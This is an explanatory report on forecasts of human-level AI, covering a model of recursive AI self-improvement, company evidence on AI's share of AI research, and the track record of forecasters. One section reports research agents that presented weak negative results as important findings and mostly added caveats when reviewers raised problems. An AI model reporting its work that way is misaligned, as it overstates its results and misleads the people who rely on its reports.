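At *r* = 1, the number of researchers and the work needed for the next doubling both double, so every doubling takes equally long. Above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the work, and progress accelerates without more chips. Below 1, progress slows down.

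| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. When *r* is close to the threshold, the difference is small at first. The first three doublings take 2.7 years at *r* = 1.2 and 3.6 years at *r* = 0.8. At *r* = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 3.4 years, which no real process could achieve. *r* must eventually fall, if only because software can only get so efficient.

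The model includes only the number of AI researchers the company can run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. A company could also use its research to make each AI more intelligent, so the model may understate the possible growth.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that science slows down as it advances, because the more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to understand the rest. They called this the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways they thought people might obtain the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch.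 Allen and Greaves thought understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's book. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome is too small to describe so many unique circuits. He estimated that the part of the genome specifying the brain compresses to about 25 million bytes. Like Newman's comparison with the Unix operating system, this estimate limits how long the design can be without limiting how hard it is to find.

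The dispute mattered less than either side expected, because developers built language models from scratch without needing a detailed theory of the brain. But a similar brake could slow AI research itself, and *r* measures how strong that brake is.

Naam made a mathematical version of the argument in 2014, in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. He taught at Singularity University at the time, but he saw good reasons to think the Singularity was not imminent, in a passage quoted in *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014). One was that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. Naam calculated that if the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2.

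The calculation assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build only a mind of 1, but it starts with such a team building a mind of 2. If we keep the square law but start from what the team achieved, the AI builds a successor of 2.83, and later generations approach 4. Naam was still right that such a law prevents an explosion. In the model above, it corresponds to *r* = 0.5, with each doubling taking twice as long as the last.

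In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, the science-fiction writer William Hertling (2014) replied that Naam had overlooked copying. He agreed that no AI would surpass humanity within days or weeks. But if the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI will need about 100 computers after ten years and only one after twenty. The world could then have millions of such AIs, even if none was more intelligent than the first. Hertling admitted that the numbers in such arguments are so uncertain that the Singularity might be a hundred years off instead of twenty or thirty.

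The best measurements of diminishing returns come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over the same period, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. That makes *r* about 5 for chips, far above the threshold, even though people often cite the finding as evidence against an intelligence explosion. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's estimates imply an *r* of about a third. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without stopping the loop, provided the supply of AI researchers grows faster still.

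### Estimates of r for AI software

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) looked at how quickly past research had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, so *r* could well be above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, centred on 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top 0.6 times as long. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by researchers at Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

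Economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR made a simpler estimate of *r* in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They divided the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. According to one study, the computation needed to reach a given ability fell to a third each year. The leading companies' staff and computing power also roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1, the threshold.

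The result is very sensitive to the first figure. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to about 2.1. Developers don't publish enough about their recent training runs for outsiders to tell which figure is right. Even a precise figure would describe research done by people, and AI systems may not share their abilities or working habits.

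### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. In the simple loop, the number of researchers grows while the number of chips stays the same, so the researchers may end up waiting for results.

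Hertling had made this point in his reply to Naam. If an AI tests 1,000 ideas, and each test occupies all its computers for 12 hours, one round of improvements takes 1.4 years, however quickly it generates the ideas.

Suppose research effort is the square root of the number of researchers times the number of experiments. If the researchers double and the experiments don't, effort rises by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. But if better software also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, effort doubles and the threshold returns to 1. Eth and Davidson rely on this second possibility, since better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for training runs and experiments in the past.

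The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas may work only in large models, as Erdil argues, in which case progress would stall if companies stopped adding chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because those were the models they were building. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

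Nobody has settled this with data. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for experiments by comparing companies' choices as wages and computing prices changed. Both later worked on Cunningham's paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

Training a new system takes months, which sets another limit. Ord shows that growth can run towards infinity on a fixed date only if the time for each loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the fifth would take only three months. If nobody can train and test a new generation in less time than that, the loop stops getting shorter. Each generation could still bring a bigger improvement than the one before, so progress might remain extremely fast by ordinary standards.

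### What AI companies report

Most evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

Even if Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work that it leads, the other 74% would limit the company to about 1.35 times its earlier pace. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead, or smaller, if researchers mostly give it work they would otherwise have skipped.

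Anthropic also says it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR found that the company's own index had been rising almost twice as fast as before, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled. A faster pace could also have causes other than AI's help with research.

Surveys of staff suggest larger effects. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of such gains. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since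 then, so the experiment is better evidence about self-reports than about today's models.

Other company figures measure activity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't give scarce chips to coding agents unless it found them useful, but neither figure measures how much sooner the next model will be ready.

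In one test of judgment, Anthropic's staff compared decisions people had made during AI research with those Claude would have made. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is also a company's assessment of its own product.

Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). If the loop were already strong, its effects should appear first inside the leading companies, but he read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. That counts against the claim that an explosion has begun, but it is weaker evidence that AI has stopped helping, because researchers tend to give better models harder tasks, which can keep the success rate level while the work improves.

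### Research that the original authors rejected

An independent test suggests that AI still does part of research badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. The agent could not look up the answers because the papers' results weren't public. The original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

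The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed directions similar to the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. These never recommended acceptance, and they noticed many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after, although they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

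Two papers are a very small sample, reviewers may be harsh on a paper about their own question if they know a machine wrote it, and newer models may do better. Still, the failures are informative because more money would not have fixed them. In other experiments, agents have beaten experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, but a program can score every attempt at that task, whereas no program could have detected that these agents' question needed a better experiment.

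Such agents can still speed up research that people direct. But once AI does the engineering, further gains depend on whether it can also help choose the experiments.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues use these pieces to test whether AI progress could now accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where each doubling of training computation went with a rise of about 4.5 points among past models. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. If *r* is 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research productivity, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

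They estimate the actual increase from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by only 48%, and each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

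This is the best available estimate, but it depends on *r*. A gain of 9% per point would already be enough if *r* were above about 1.8, which is well within Davidson and Houlden's range. If the true productivity gain were twofold instead of fourfold, *r* would have to be above 3.5.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity had risen only 1.5-fold after the first ten points and fourfold after all 16. The last six points would then have been above the threshold, although the average was not. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

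They also explain why one might begin and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computation to zero, the total only halves. Progress would surge for a while and then be limited by the process AI can't improve.

### How many years the loop could save

AI can bring the date closer without a self-sustaining loop, because companies are still adding chips and staff. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and software efficiency about threefold. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing computation about 15-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year, and the combined increase would be 45-fold. Progress that would have taken ten years would then take about seven.

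If growth in training computation falls to 2.5-fold a year, as spending limits may require, the same progress would take over 13 years without extra help from AI. If software improved twice as fast, it would take just under nine. Doubling the pace of software progress would more than make up for the slowdown, but it would shorten a 50-year wait only to about 36 years. AI would have to speed up research many times over to reduce a wait of several decades to a few years.

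To bring the date closer, AI would also have to speed up the right research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI takes over AI research. Companies increasingly train their models for coding and AI research, and a system can become superb at these without improving much at work that is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. If human-level AI needs an idea that is still missing, thousands of agents that make existing methods cheaper might not find it. But they might find it, since one way to score better on a benchmark is to discover how a model can learn from a few examples and keep learning after its release.

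## What dates do forecasters give, and how reliable have such dates been?

Forecasts made in 2026 for human-level AI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to the 2050s. The dates differ partly because forecasters were answering different questions and partly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

### The newest forecasts

The most distant dates come from a panel of experts (AI scientists, company leaders, economists and policy researchers) and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming that it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. To pass the institute's demanding test for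 AGI, a system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

These dates sound earlier than they are because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The median expert gave a conditional chance of 75% by 2065, which puts the 62.5% point in about 2057. But the same expert gave 25% by 2039, or about 20% without the condition, which still leaves a substantial chance of an early date.

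Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. A weakly general system has to pass a few modest tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stricter definition of general AI also requires a system to assemble a complicated model car.

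The AI Futures Project, a small research group, gives still earlier dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, was more cautious. On Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

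AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It released its newest survey in 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table also includes two answers from the 2023 survey. Dates in the table are medians unless the entry gives a probability.

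| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Arrival before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
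| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | – | About 2054 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | – | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | – | October 2032 |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
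| Authors of *AI 2027* | November 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | – | 25% chance by 2027 |

People who run AI companies also expect AGI within a few years. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts his prediction with a study of experts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. His colleague Demis Hassabis told reporters in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029.

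Such companies need investors to believe that AI will soon be worth a great deal. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI seriously. But company leaders see new models months before anyone else, so their dates may contain real information. Outsiders can't easily separate that information from the salesmanship.

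### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The wording of a question can move the answer by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

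AI Impacts asked different groups of researchers the two questions, so few could notice the conflict. It also first asked the occupations group about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and picturing a real job may remind people of obstacles they overlook when they think about "every task". The wording made less difference to the dates by which researchers saw a 10% chance, which were 2027 and 2037. Quoting 2047 as the opinion of AI researchers requires a reason to trust it more than 2116.

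The form of the question also affects the dates people give. Their answers tend to imply later dates when they are given a year and asked for a probability than when they are given a probability and asked for a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so an expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040, but expects her colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already found a related error in an earlier report, which treated forecasts of what panellists would say as probabilities of the events themselves, and the institute corrected it.

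Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his annual *State of AI Report* in October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about the report, that nobody will be able to score the prediction. By contrast, Hassabis has proposed a test that hardly anyone could dispute. A developer would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it worked out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

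Some researchers think that AGI, loosely defined, already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. But 52% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

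*AI 2027* gave roughly even odds that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027, while the median member of the expert panel gave about a 20% chance that it would outperform 90th-percentile professionals by 2039. Definitions don't explain this gap, because surpassing top experts is harder and should have the later date. The panel's limit on cost and its need for agreement could account for a few years of the difference. *AI 2027* also assumed no deliberate slowdown and had six more months of evidence. The rest of the gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

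Forecasters show the same disagreement when they all answer the same precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed on 80% of METR's software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. When the survey opened, the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours would then take only another 1.2 doublings, but the experts allowed more than three years for it, so they must have expected a sharp slowdown. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

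### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely have changed direction twice in two years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals, since a group's average can change just because different people answered. Most moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and to later ones in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The table shows the median dates given by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*.

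| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| About January 2026 | AI can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
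| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

These forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 even though AI progress was speeding up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had seen fairly good arguments that a huge increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached less than half of that. Anyone who had given such a jump a fair chance then had to lower the probability of the earliest dates.

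Forecasts moved earlier in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including strong results from new models and the rapid growth of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier. The update also cites METR's new set of tasks, which made past progress look faster. The shift therefore came partly from better measurement of old models and partly from a new opinion about how good a model has to be to replace programmers.

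#### The November report

The biggest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration to 1.9 times its earlier pace. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the most aggressive one.

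Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods that mostly extrapolate recent trends. Their estimates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would affect many of the results together, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. They also wrote the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors.

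Outsiders can't check the report either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of it was open to several interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but forecasters are moving their dates by years because of evidence they have not seen.

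Not everyone moved as far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks many people were belatedly accepting what AI companies had been telling them for months. In his Hinton Lectures that month, Paul Christiano predicted much faster gains within a year or two (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Christiano formerly led AI safety work for the US government and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's internal data. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks its models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

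Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and METR's from Anthropic, and the year may have gone differently at the two companies. Another difference is that METR's figure is based on benchmark scores, while Naam's is based on real research tasks.

### Forecasts that were too early

Some founders of AI research were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Programs could already prove theorems in logic, which most people find hard. Researchers seem to have assumed that things everyone finds easy,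 such as recognizing a face, would be even easier for computers.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his date on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that a brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach human level by about 2010. By 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator was already more than three times as fast as his estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person.

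These are famous failures, and people remember failures better than ordinary forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to examine the record more systematically, using a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which the researchers reduced to a single year for each prediction. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which it was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

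Armstrong and Sotala based their comparison of experts with non-experts on a misread column in the database. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the database didn't record who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. Their study is therefore no evidence that experts know as little as anyone else.

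The cluster at 15 to 25 years remains, and it is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who says "in about twenty years", though that answer could still be right. It was wrong in 1960, but the same forecast made in 2012 pointed to 2032, the current Metaculus median for general AI.

Kurzweil made many predictions specific enough to check, and he rates their accuracy much higher than other people do. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong later recruited volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they rated fewer than half true. Another group judged 105 of his predictions for 2019 and rated more than half false. This is a poor record on the details of everyday technology, but it doesn't settle whether he is right about human-level AI by 2029, a date that many forecasters now consider plausible.

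Leaders in the AI industry have missed dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has graded five well-known predictions and counts four as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But AI Forecast Ledger is a small website that selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Todd scored a broader set and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, since most of what they expected in six months happened within six to 18 months.

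#### Grading *AI 2027*

When work on *AI 2027* began, the date in its title was close to Kokotajlo's median, Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and most of his co-authors expected a later date still. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as a world in which AI progresses faster than in about 80% of the futures the team considered possible.

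The scenario gives many figures for particular months, so real progress can be measured against it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario places 13 months after its start would take 20 months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to 70–90%. They had expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. They had also overestimated how much the public would be talking about AI. But they underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

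Critics objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's help with research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. That figure matters more than the rest because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

By November the authors had concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, assuming METR was right. Within a year, the measure furthest behind schedule had moved ahead of it. Either AI's usefulness in research rose extraordinarily fast in 2026, or nobody can measure it well enough to grade such a prediction. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

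### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasts of what AI would achieve within a year or two have more often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7%, and the best system reached 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system met that standard in July 2025.

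According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), superforecasters earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where the best of them stayed accurate for years. In geopolitics, it usually works to assume that little will change in the next twelve months, but that assumption works badly for a technology whose abilities double several times in a year.

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts and the public with 18 months of results. All three groups underestimated AI, though the experts did so by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecasts were also too low. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September. His biggest mistake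 was assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. People who expect AI to spread slowly can point to that prediction.

A group with short timelines was also fairly accurate about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half the participants in a survey on what AI would achieve during 2025 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the participants were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public interest in AI. This is some evidence for their view of the next few years. But many were young AI professionals who had volunteered, and predicting next year's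 scores correctly doesn't show that they know which scores amount to human-level AI.

Experts were further off about mathematics than about any of these benchmarks. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He had produced the proof with Claude, and it has more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks a week later and found no fault. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

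Mathematicians still have to digest the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognized it. Because Alpöge took part in the work, people can also dispute whether AI solved the problem. Even so, the median was probably about 28 years too late. That miss alone does not prove that the researchers were badly calibrated, because a good forecaster's median should be too late about half the time. But few people had given an early date much chance. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, and Marcus dismissed a similar prediction by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, as "pure fantasy".

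#### Survey medians for human-level AI

Experts' dates for human-level AI moved very little until recently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040 to 2050. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT had come out.

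The median therefore moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though AlphaGo, GPT-3 and many other advances appeared in that period, and then by 13 years in the following year. If researchers had been updating their forecasts steadily, the change would probably have been more gradual, though each survey also reached a different set of people. Their date for the automation of every occupation moved even more, from 2164 to 2116. After such a large correction, another wouldn't be surprising, but we can't tell from the survey which way it would go.

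### Why "biological anchors" failed

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed forecast of transformative AI in 2020. Like Moravec, she compared machines with biology, but she estimated the computation needed to train an AI system rather than to run one. One of her estimates was based on the computation a brain does in its first 30 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it performs 10¹⁵ a second. Another was based on the computation done by all nervous systems throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on how much data a neural network about as large as a brain might need.

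Cotra then asked when a developer could afford that much computation. The answer depended on how fast chips became cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms reduced the computation needed. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later review of Cotra's forecast. Alexander was impressed that she had come close on spending and chip prices, because this meant she had more or less foreseen the rush to build data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Her figure came mainly from a single paper that measured progress on one image-recognition task.

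That mistake can turn a short timeline into a long one, even with everything else in the model unchanged. If AI needs algorithms 1,000 times as efficient as today's, they would take about 26 years to arrive at 30% annual improvement and a little over six years at 200%.

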